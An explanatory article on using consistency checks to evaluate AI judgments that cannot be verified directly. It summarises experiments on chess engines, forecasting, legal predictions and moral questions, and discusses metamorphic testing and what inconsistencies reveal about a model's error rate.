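# Consistency checks on AI judgment about questions whose answers cannot be verified

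## Judging an adviser whose answers nobody can check

A consistency check tests an AI system when nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks the system several related questions and looks at whether the answers fit together. This test is a fallback for questions such as whether a painless death harms an animal. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer that question in seconds and usually give reasons, but nobody can check whether the answer is right. Physiologists may be able to establish that a cow felt nothing when she died, but not whether she lost anything by not waking up the next day. That depends on whether missing a future is bad for a creature that never thought about one. Philosophers disagree about this. Neither side has a proof from premises that the other accepts, and there is no expert both would defer to.

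Machine-learning researchers call the correct answer used to grade a system's output the *ground truth*. A question is *uncheckable* when no available observation, proof or better-placed judge can settle whether an answer to it is correct. Such a question may or may not have a correct answer. In the case of the cow, there may be a fact that nobody has yet demonstrated, or no fact at all.

### Why the ground truth may be missing

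*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by the computer scientists Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), covers forecasts, chess and legal decisions, which are hard to grade for quite different reasons.

A forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. One of their questions is whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035. Anyone will be able to check the answer then, but a person who has to act on the forecast sooner has nothing to compare it with. Even afterwards, a single outcome shows little about the forecaster, since an event can happen without refuting someone who gave it a 30% chance. Scoring a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts and time to learn their outcomes.

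The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays better than any person, so people can't reliably check its evaluation of a single position. It gives each position a number between −1 (the player to move loses) and 1 (that player wins), which estimates the result if both sides play perfectly. The engine's overall strength is easy to establish from game results. But if it gives a position 0.3 and a grandmaster would have said 0, the grandmaster is probably wrong, and there is no stronger human to ask. The same problem arises with any *superhuman judgment*, meaning judgment claimed to be better than that of the best human judges, because those judges can no longer be relied on to grade it.

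In ethics and much of philosophy, we may never learn the right answer. The question about the cow has no resolution date and no game result to check an answer against. A claim of superhuman moral judgment would add the chess problem. If a model disagreed with nearly every living ethicist about the cow, that might be a mistake or the improvement its makers had promised, and the disagreement would look the same either way.

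Real decisions can combine these obstacles. A judge who refuses bail for fear of another crime will never learn whether the suspect would have committed it, because the suspect is in jail. Even if people knew, they could still disagree about whether the decision was fair, as Fluri and colleagues point out.

### People already ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of the nine categories for these conversations, but the four largest were health, career, relationships and money. The ranking probably understates the moral content, since a question about leaving a sick partner would presumably go under relationships.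 The researchers graded Claude's replies for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which one can look for without knowing what the right advice would have been. Anthropic describes what good guidance is, and how to measure it, as an open question.

Reliance of this sort seems to be growing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 68,000 prompts from public usage data and found that people increasingly treated language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. They saw similar trends in a second data set of 140,000 prompts from 52 participants, and people were often unaware of the habit. Stated attitudes are also changing in at least one community. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* reports on a survey of American Latter-day Saints in which acceptance of AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas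 rose from about 25% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes a Wharton study in which most people would not have preferred ethical advice from a computer, but changed their attitude after seeing how good it seemed, although finding advice impressive does not verify it.

Seth Lazar is a philosopher at Johns Hopkins and the Australian National University who works on AI and moral philosophy. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, he concludes that today's most capable systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. His evidence includes a small 2025 experiment in which people and models each wrote a moral analysis of twelve short cases. Judges who did not know the source rated the models' work at least as highly. Adding irrelevant detail to the cases lowered the models' ratings, but in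 a later test with 1,000 cases, distracting material hardly affected whether models identified the morally relevant features.

His group also revisited MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote a detailed marking scheme for each case. The best models had earned only 60 to 70% on it. When the group asked models to write their own marking schemes and compared these with the philosophers', the score rose as high as 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

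These results deserve weight, but they measure how closely a model's reasoning resembles that of human raters and experts, or how much it pleases them. Lazar himself distrusts raters' preferences, which length and style easily sway. None of the experiments shows that a verdict is correct, and he does not claim otherwise. Others are more cautious even about the models' reasoning. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that a 2026 paper in *Nature* by its researcher May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and other universities explains why current tests fall short of proving moral competence.

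### Reasonableness in place of correct verdicts

Most published tests of moral ability rely on an assumed ground truth. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar examined 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 compare a model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd-workers or experts. They think this is a mistake except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Voting does not help much, because different ways of combining the votes yield different "truths" and nobody has a principled way to choose among them.

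The combined view may be inconsistent even when each person's view is consistent. Suppose Anna believes that fish feel pain and that angling is wrong if they do, so she thinks angling is wrong. Ben agrees that fish feel pain but does not think this makes angling wrong. Carla thinks angling would be wrong if fish felt pain, but doubts that they do. Ben and Carla both see nothing wrong with angling. Majorities of two to one then hold that fish feel pain, that angling is wrong if they do, and that angling is not wrong, but these claims cannot all be true.

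Snoswell and colleagues propose an alternative that draws on the political philosopher John Rawls. People in a pluralistic society require one another to be reasonable, not to hold the correct moral views. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Others can predict such an agent and cooperate with it. Of the 69 papers, 28 test consistency and 10 test whether verdicts stay within acceptable bounds.

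This is a sensible standard for an adviser, but meeting it doesn't make the advice right. Two models could both meet it and give opposite answers about the cow. Lazar grants that a thoroughgoing libertarian who bases morality on selfish non-interference would count as reasonable, and he is unsure whether the standard is adequate for much more powerful systems. The range of acceptable answers is also based on human views. A model with better judgment than people might reach a correct verdict outside that range, and the standard would count the verdict against it. Many people once considered opposition to slavery unreasonable in the same way.

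In his own work on consistency, Lazar distinguishes giving the same answer to the same question (consistency, in his narrow sense) from giving the same answer when only morally irrelevant details change (robustness). He is most interested in coherence, which is whether answers to relevantly different questions make sense together. To measure it, his group built 100 ladders of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one below it, for example because it saves more lives. The models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The group then matched each ladder against 30 other statements, with 20 forced choices for each rung. If a model prefers rung five to rung four, rung five should also do better against any given one of those statements.

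The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure. A base model, which has not had the training that turns a model into an assistant, scored 10%. Lazar had expected the best models to be more coherent. He also cautions that forced choices between fairly arbitrary statements do not show how a model would act in practice.

### The idea of a consistency check

The ladders are an elaborate version of a simple check, which Fluri and colleagues illustrate with football. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the forecaster says 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and anyone can tell this years before the first match without knowing anything about the players.

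A consistency check asks a system related questions and tests whether its answers fit together as the correct answers must. For example, if a model says that a painless death does a cow no harm, but says the opposite when the same question is reworded, one of those answers is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

Consistency checks can show that at least one of an adviser's answers is wrong, but passing them is only weak evidence that the answers are right. A forecaster who says 50% and 80% passes the football check and may still be badly mistaken about Argentina.

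Fluri and colleagues claim that inconsistent answers reveal an error, but warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Both points can be challenged. The first holds only if the correct answers really are related in the way the check assumes, which is clear in football and much less clear in ethics. The second would be weaker if consistent systems turned out in practice to be mostly correct.

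### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its input, the *prompt*, contains the user's question and often more, such as earlier turns of the conversation and instructions from the company that runs the service. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software then picks one, usually with some chance involved, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the model assigns 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no" as its one-word answer about the cow, about six out of ten people who ask the identical question will get a yes and four will get a no.

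A setting called the *temperature* controls how much room chance has. The model assigns each possible token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and at temperature *T* the probability of picking that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If the 60–40 split occurs at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds, from 3:2 to 9:4, so the model answers "yes" about 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model should in theory always choose the most likely token, but Fluri and colleagues note that OpenAI's models varied somewhat even at temperature zero. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Chance affects each step, and a small difference early on can lead to the opposite conclusion.

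People disagree about whether such a process amounts to moral reasoning. According to IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, two recent studies suggest that AI systems can produce convincing ethical language without reasoning about morality. A consistency check doesn't require settling this dispute, because it tests only the answers.

The prompt can influence those answers in unintended ways. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models' responses highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". When a verdict changes between two versions of a question, the cause may be the wording or chance. To tell these apart, a tester asks the identical question several times. The share of cases in which the verdict changes anyway is the *noise floor*, and only changes in excess of it are evidence that the wording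 matters. Fluri and colleagues ran such a control on their forecasting questions by asking the same question four times. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the large discrepancies (gaps of more than 20 percentage points) they had found between paraphrases.

Asking a question repeatedly also makes it less clear what counts as a model's verdict. Lazar considers a model whose individual answers vary but converge on a clear result over many samples. He asks whether the variance makes the model morally incompetent or whether the pooled result is its true answer. He expects that pooling will soon yield a fairly coherent moral agent while single answers still vary quite a lot. Hardly anyone deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask twenty times, so the single answer is the one that matters to them.

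## What a consistency check is

A consistency check links a relation between questions to a relation between their answers. In the definition that Fluri and colleagues give, the tester has questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with unknown correct answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The tester does know that whenever the questions stand in some relation *P*, the correct answers must stand in some relation *Q*:

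*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …).

The tester then finds questions for which *P* holds, asks the model those questions, and checks whether its answers satisfy *Q*. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, because the correct answers would satisfy *Q*.

In the World Cup example, *x*₁ asks whether Argentina will win the 2026 tournament and *x*₂ asks whether it will survive the group stage. *P* is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", which anyone can confirm from the tournament's rules. *Q* requires the first probability to be no higher than the second. A forecaster who gives 50% for winning and 40% for surviving the group stage violates *Q*. If both forecasts were right, then over 100 tournaments played under the same conditions, Argentina would survive the group stage 40 times and win the tournament 50 times. At least ten of those wins would have to come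 in tournaments where it was eliminated in the group stage, which is impossible. At least one forecast must therefore be wrong, and both would be if Argentina's real chances were 12% and 90%.

The tester must be sure that *P* is true and that *Q* follows from it. Fluri and colleagues also assume that every question has a correct answer. That assumption is harmless for football and chess but may be false for the question about the cow.

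A tester can show that a model is inconsistent by finding one violation. To show that the model is always consistent, the tester would have to check every possible set of related questions, which is computationally very hard for most properties.

### Testing software without an answer key

Software engineers had this problem long before chatbots. Many programs have no *test oracle*, a procedure for deciding whether the program's output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs without one. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester can easily confirm that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest. If every road runs both ways, however, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so the tester runs the program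 again in the other direction. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

Another of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, it returns (0, 0, ⅓), and substituting these numbers into the equations confirms that the answer is correct. The tester then swaps the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, and the program reports that no solution exists. Substitution alone would have missed the bug, because the program's first answer was correct.

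The name "metamorphic" refers to turning one test case into another. Testers had used some mathematical identities this way before 1998, but *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) credits Chen with extending the idea to relations of any type, including inequalities. The survey gives the example of a search engine, which should not return more results when the user adds a word to the query. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so it passed. The World Cup check has the same form, with probabilities in place of result counts.

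The asymmetry between failing and passing a check was also known by then. Chen and colleagues note it in computer scientist Manuel Blum's program checkers, which automatically verify another program's output.

Testers now use metamorphic testing widely on language models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies that connect the two, and describe each metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness. Fluri and colleagues present their checks as a form of metamorphic testing. They focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, whereas earlier testers mostly dealt with answers that were difficult but possible to obtain.

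### Five kinds of relation

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations that researchers have used to test language software. Most require two answers to be the same or to differ in a particular way. Checks on moral questions can usefully be divided into checks of invariance, negation, monotonicity, transitivity and exchange of roles. Some of these rely only on logic and the meanings of words. Others need a moral premise, and answers that conflict with the premise can fail the check without contradicting each other.

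In an *invariance check*, the tester changes something irrelevant and expects the same answer. "Is it wrong to read your partner's messages without asking?" and "Is reading your partner's messages without permission wrong?" are the same question, so their meaning alone requires the same answer. If the tester instead changes the partner's name from Tom to Ahmed, the check also relies on the premise that names make no moral difference, which hardly anyone would dispute. But if the tester replaces a husband of twenty years with a boyfriend of two weeks, a model could reasonably give different answers.

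Checking a judgment against its negation requires only logic. A model's answers contradict each other if one says it is permissible to hide a son's arrest from his dying father and another says it is impermissible. The tester must negate the verdict, though, rather than the act. "Is it wrong to tell him?" and "Is it wrong not to tell him?" can both be answered no, because telling him may be optional. Treating these questions as opposites assumes that one of the two choices must be wrong, which is a moral claim.

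A *monotonicity* check tests whether changing a question in one direction ever moves the answer in the opposite direction. Logic is enough to justify the check when one claim includes the other. For example, a model that says lying is always wrong must also say that lying to spare a friend's feelings is wrong. When the cases differ in degree, the tester needs a moral premise. Suppose a model says you may break a lunch date to drive a stranger with a broken arm to hospital. It should then say the same about a stranger having a heart attack, but only if we assume that a greater need justifies at least as much as a smaller one.

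*Transitivity* concerns comparisons. If stealing a colleague's research is worse than stealing her bicycle, and stealing her bicycle is worse than stealing her lunch, then stealing her research is worse than stealing her lunch. Most people would say this is part of what "worse" means. If they are right, the check requires only logic. A minority of philosophers deny that moral comparisons are always transitive and would call transitivity a substantive assumption.

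Role exchange is the hardest check to classify because only some versions of it depend on moral assumptions. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over an unpaid bill, and each gives the model the same facts and asks which of them is more to blame. If the model tells each that the other is more to blame, its verdicts are incompatible under any moral theory. A tester can also swap the people inside the story, so that Ben reads Anna's diary instead of Anna reading Ben's. The model should then judge Ben as it judged Anna, but only if nothing about them apart from their roles matters. Someone who thinks that relations between men and women in general bear on the case could object. A tester can also swap the outcomes of acting and not acting. Expecting the verdict to follow the outcomes assumes that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which many ethicists reject.

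### Errors in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues first tried their framework on chess, where the consistency relations follow from the rules. The chess engine they tested, Leela, evaluates a position by searching ahead, and the number of *nodes* measures how much it searches. They allowed it 400 nodes per evaluation, which they consider enough for superhuman play, and ran four checks.

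When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result, so Leela's evaluation should be the same before and after (allowing for the change of sides). The evaluation should also stay about the same after the move Leela recommends. If White and Black exchange all their pieces and everything else is mirrored to match, the player to move has the same prospects as before. In positions with no pawns and no castling rights, the direction of the board does not matter, so rotating or reflecting it should not change the evaluation.

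For the first three checks, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from a database of master games. The fourth check needed positions with many pieces but no pawns, which are rare in real games, so they generated 200,000 at random. The table shows the share of positions where two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount. On Leela's scale, a draw and a certain win differ by 1.

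| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colours exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

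Large discrepancies were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move was played, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Even a novice who couldn't evaluate the position can see that the two estimates are inconsistent.

More search made the engine more consistent. The recommended-move check found gaps above 0.05 in 53.9% of positions with a single node (which amounts to no search), 19.5% with 400 nodes, and 6.5% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues call this improvement slow, since eight times as much search, from 400 nodes to 3,200, reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Serious failures became rarer fastest. Over the same increase, gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%, and at 3,200 nodes there were none above 0.75.

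Rare errors are hard to find by random sampling, so the researchers also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, using Leela at 1,600 nodes. The algorithm started with 1,000 random boards and selected those whose evaluation changed most when the board was turned by 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between the selected boards, made small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting over. After 50,000 boards, it had found evaluation gaps above 0.75 in 0.09% of them, compared with 0.01% under random sampling.

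The paper's claim that adversarial search finds up to nine times more failures comes from this result, which amounts to roughly 45 boards against 5. Two further runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. For gaps above 0.05, the algorithm found fewer failures than random sampling (8.9% against 15.0%), as expected of a method that looks for large gaps. The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, but a tester who samples at random and finds no failures may not have looked hard enough.

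The researchers also tested two versions of Stockfish, a rival engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by human experts. They adjusted the amount of search so that each version played about as well as Leela. Despite this similar strength, the neural version had gaps above 0.25 on the recommended-move check in 5.1% of positions, about three times the rule-based version's 1.6%. The likely reason is that the rule-based version needed about fifty times as many nodes to play at that level. When the researchers gave both versions the same number of nodes, the rule-based version was no longer more consistent.

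### Forecasts and legal decisions

The language models in the study were the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Both are several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but the design of the tests is less dated.

Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 sets of forecasting questions and scored each violation from 0 to 1. For negation, they asked for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, and measured how far the sum was from 1. For paraphrase, they worded one question in four ways and took the gap between the highest and lowest answers. For monotonicity, they asked for forecasts for five future years, such as the men's 100-metre record in each year. A record cannot get slower, so those forecasts have to stay level or fall. The violation is (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the rank correlation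 between the forecasts and the order they should be in.

The last check uses Bayes' rule. For two events *A* and *B*,

Pr(*A* | *B*) · Pr(*B*) = Pr(*B* | *A*) · Pr(*A*),

where Pr(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* given that *B* happens. Both sides equal the probability that both events happen. *A* might be a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and *B* a Republican victory in the popular vote. The researchers asked for all four probabilities separately and took the square root of the difference between the two sides.

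They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. To reduce the influence of chance, they asked each question several times and used the median answer. These are the shares of strong violations at temperature zero:

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

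GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues think this suggests that complicated checks may still expose errors once models have learned to pass simple ones. That may be true, but the figures exaggerate the contrast. Because of the square root, a difference of just over 0.04 between the two sides counts as a strong violation. A model that answers 50% for *A*, 50% for *B*, 90% for *B* given *A* and 80% for *A* given *B* gets 0.45 on one side and 0.40 on the other, and fails. The negation check would allow an error of 20 percentage points.

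In many of its worst negation failures, GPT-3.5 overlooked the word "not", or worked out the right probability and then reported the one for the opposite event. These answers were still wrong, but poor forecasting may not have been the cause.

The researchers also told the models to write down the opposite question first and make sure that the two probabilities added up to 1. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its violations of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five sets of questions, so both may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the instructions made GPT-4 more consistent on the other checks. Good results on a check that developers trained a model to pass may therefore not show that the model is consistent in general.

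The legal experiments covered two kinds of decision. In one, a version of BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, read the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the state had violated the human rights convention. When the researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction rarely changed, and only when the predicted probability of a violation had been close to 50%. They then used the model's internal workings to identify the fact it weighted most heavily. Rewording that fact reversed half of the predictions of no violation, but only 7% of the predictions of a violation. As in chess, the result depended heavily on what the researchers chose to test.

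In the other experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether suspects should get bail. The researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered copies of each, five with a more serious record and five with a less serious one. For 78 suspects (5%), the model was more lenient on a more serious record or stricter on a less serious one at least once. Most of these cases involved the answer "undecided". Ten were outright reversals, and in three of those the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a worse record. At a higher temperature the total was 21. The researchers attribute the low numbers to the simple task, since a model that sees only a few facts about each suspect can apply a simple rule to everyone. They add that such a rule may not be legally correct.

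The bail check depends on a moral premise. Earlier researchers had used the same records to ask whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked instead whether the suspect should get bail, because an extra offence might conceivably lower the real risk of another crime, for instance if the conviction frightened the suspect. However, they considered it definitely unfair to release a person because of a worse record. Most people would agree, but this is a judgment about fairness and does not follow from logic.

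Researchers have since tested the consistency of newer models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) directly continues the forecasting work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It tests whether each model consistently handles the concept it identifies in a benchmark question. Benchmark questions have known answers, and so do the financial questions that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova used to test two frontier model families in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026). They found that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent.

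### Soundness over completeness

Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that hold without exception because they wanted *soundness*, which means that every violation is a real error. This sacrifices *completeness*, which means finding all the errors. A chess tester could, for example, flag every position in which an extra pawn lowers a player's evaluation. This check would apply to far more positions than the forced-move check and would probably catch more mistakes. But an extra pawn sometimes hurts a player by blocking their own pieces, so somebody would have to examine every flagged position, which could be impossible with nobody stronger than Leela to consult.

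Using strict checks makes sense for a first demonstration. If a single failed check is supposed to prove that a superhuman system made a mistake, the system's defenders must not be able to reply that the tester misunderstood the position. Fluri and colleagues expect that testers may have to relax this standard as models improve and strict checks find fewer failures. People or trusted models would then vet the results.

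Soundness is harder to achieve in ordinary language than in chess. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for the forecasting test, and the researchers removed the invalid ones they found by hand but said they might have missed some. One of their published examples asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. A paraphrase asks about 100 "casualties", which normally include the wounded, so a forecaster could give it a higher probability without making a mistake.

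Experiments by Cho and colleagues show how common such false alarms can be when software generates the tests. They applied 36 of their relations to GPT-4 and two open models, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 test runs, and on average 18% of the tests failed. When the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real errors. In one real error, GPT-4 correctly answered that one sentence neither followed from another nor contradicted it, then changed its answer when a paraphrase replaced the original. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all tests exposed a real error, and another 7% failed because of mistakes in the testing. Using a language model to rewrite the questions did not eliminate the false alarms.

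## What a detected inconsistency proves

Suppose a man who is moving abroad asks a model whether it would be wrong to have his healthy old dog put down. The model says yes. He asks again in a new conversation, writing "put to sleep" this time, and the model says it would not be wrong. The argument that the model has made a mistake goes like this:

1. The two questions have the same correct answer, if they have one at all.
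2. They do have a correct answer.
3. The model gave different answers, and each was its judgment on the question.
4. So at least one of its judgments is wrong.

We can accept this conclusion without knowing whether killing the dog is wrong, because it follows from the premises. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) reasons the same way about people. She writes that there is no broad agreement on which moral claims are true, but that someone who believes both a claim and its denial must be wrong about one of them. She also thinks people can be inconsistent without ever stating both. If I say that an act is wrong, I have to say the same when someone describes it in a Scottish accent, because the accent has no bearing on the act. If I would have said the opposite on hearing the accent, my way of forming moral judgments is inconsistent, even if I only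 ever hear one of the descriptions.

### What a failed check leaves open

The man still doesn't know which answer to act on, and he can't settle it by counting answers. If he tries ten wordings and gets seven yeses and three noes, either three or seven of the ten answers are wrong. Going with the majority assumes the model is right more often than not, which is what he wanted to find out.

He also doesn't know why the answers differ. The gentler phrase may have softened the verdict, the model may have misread one of the questions, or the difference may be due to chance. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model that contradicts itself must be unsteady. Psychologists used to think that trivial things like a dirty desk could change people's moral judgments. The experiments behind that idea failed to replicate, while experiments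 on wording have held up well. Knobe suggests that people have several intuitions that contradict each other, and that each may be perfectly stable. A model could likewise say yes to "put down" and no to "put to sleep" every time.

How much an error matters depends partly on the subject, since a mistake about hotel towels is less serious than one about a ventilator. If two questions have the same correct numerical value and the answers differ by *g*, at least one answer is off by at least *g*/2, because no value is closer than that to both. Fluri and colleagues found chess positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In the pair with the largest difference, at least one estimate was therefore off by at least 34.5 points.

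A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strongly a judgment is held. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, distinguishes between which moral intuition someone has and how strong it is. On a six-point scale of agreement, a move from 3.4 to 3.6 crosses the midpoint and reverses the verdict, although the level of agreement has barely changed. A move from 1.2 to 3.4 leaves the verdict the same but weakens firm disagreement to near neutrality. Andow argues that this second kind of change should worry moral philosophers too, because the strength of their intuitions affects which objections they take seriously and which theories they defend.

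### From conflicts to an error rate

A tester who asks many pairs of questions can use the share of conflicts to put limits on the model's error rate. Suppose there are *N* pairs of yes/no questions, and both questions in a pair have the same correct answer. The model gives 2*N* answers, and its two answers conflict in a share *d* of the pairs.

In a conflicting pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so these pairs contain exactly *dN* wrong answers. In the other (1 − *d*)*N* pairs the answers agree, which means that both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong in a share *w* of the agreeing pairs, those pairs add 2*w*(1 − *d*)*N* wrong answers. Dividing the total by 2*N* gives the error rate over all answers:

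*e* = *d*/2 + *w*(1 − *d*).

The tester has no way of knowing *w*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So all that follows is

*d*/2 ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − *d*/2.

If 20 of 100 pairs of answers conflict, and exactly one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, then those pairs contain 20 wrong answers. The error rate across all 200 answers could be anywhere from 10%, if the other 160 answers are all right, to 90%, if they are all wrong.

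If the checks find no conflicts, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A model that gave the opposite of the right answer to every moral question would be as consistent as one that was always right. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to trust a consistent model. Trusting it requires further evidence that consistent models tend to be correct.

The gap between the limits is 1 − *d*, so the more often a model contradicts itself, the more precisely we know its error rate. If it contradicts itself on every pair, the rate is exactly 50%. Contradictions alone can't prove a rate higher than that. Andow similarly argues that, without outside evidence, framing effects cannot show that people's intuitions are wrong more than half the time.

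The upper limit applies only when there are two possible answers. If the model can call an act forbidden, permitted or required, both answers in a conflicting pair may be wrong, so the upper limit rises to 100%. The lower limit is still *d*/2.

Philosophers disagree about what such figures mean for human judgment. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that framing effects make many moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied by estimating how often framing determines the judgment. In one experiment she reviews, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the people who first read a version where the buyer was a stranger, 88% thought it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the versions in the opposite order. She infers a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's judgment. The average across the significant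 effects in her review was about 20%, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She is inclined to think this is good enough for a moral intuition to deserve some initial trust.

But the 80% figure measures consistency, and Andow warns against reading it as reliability, since people can be consistently wrong. The limits above imply that if people would change one verdict in five, anywhere from 10% to 90% of their verdicts could be false.

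The 20% may also be too low. In most of these experiments, different people read the two versions, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The figures from the car experiment are consistent with anywhere from 22% to 46% of people changing their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects, so they gave the same people both versions. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, had earlier disputed similarly low estimates by the philosopher Joshua May. They also argued that framing effects would be a problem even if his numbers were right.

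Language models are easier to test in this respect. A tester can give both versions to the same model in separate conversations, so the first answer can't influence the second.

### Whether the two questions match

"Put to sleep" can also mean "sedate". If the model thought the man wanted to sedate his dog for the flight, it answered a different question and made no moral mistake. Clearer wording would remove the ambiguity, but some disagreements about whether two questions match are moral ones.

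A tester might ask a model whether a doctor may give a dying patient a lethal injection at his request, and whether she may switch off his ventilator at his request, when he would die either way. A model that says no to the injection and yes to the ventilator is inconsistent only if killing is no worse than letting die. Many ethicists think killing is worse. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), as reported by Demaree-Cotton, 56% of the respondents with doctorates in ethics said that saving people by actively killing someone is morally worse than saving them by allowing someone to die. These ethicists would see no error in the model's answers, and a tester who marks it down is assuming that they are wrong.

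Even a small difference between two versions of a question may be relevant to the answer. Some experiments describe a dilemma as facing "John" in one version and "you" in the other. Sinnott-Armstrong counts this difference as irrelevant, but Demaree-Cotton is sceptical, because readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's.

Even when two versions of a question differ only in wording, there may be room for dispute about what inconsistent answers show. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) describes a man on a pier who can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Horvath and Wiegmann asked whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" the swimmers being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other. One reader objected that talk of killing may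 make people think of an intention to kill, which usually does accompany wrongdoing. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests such an intention. Wiegmann accepted that people might be using a good rule of thumb that goes wrong in cases like this one. If so, their verdict would still be mistaken, but for an understandable reason.

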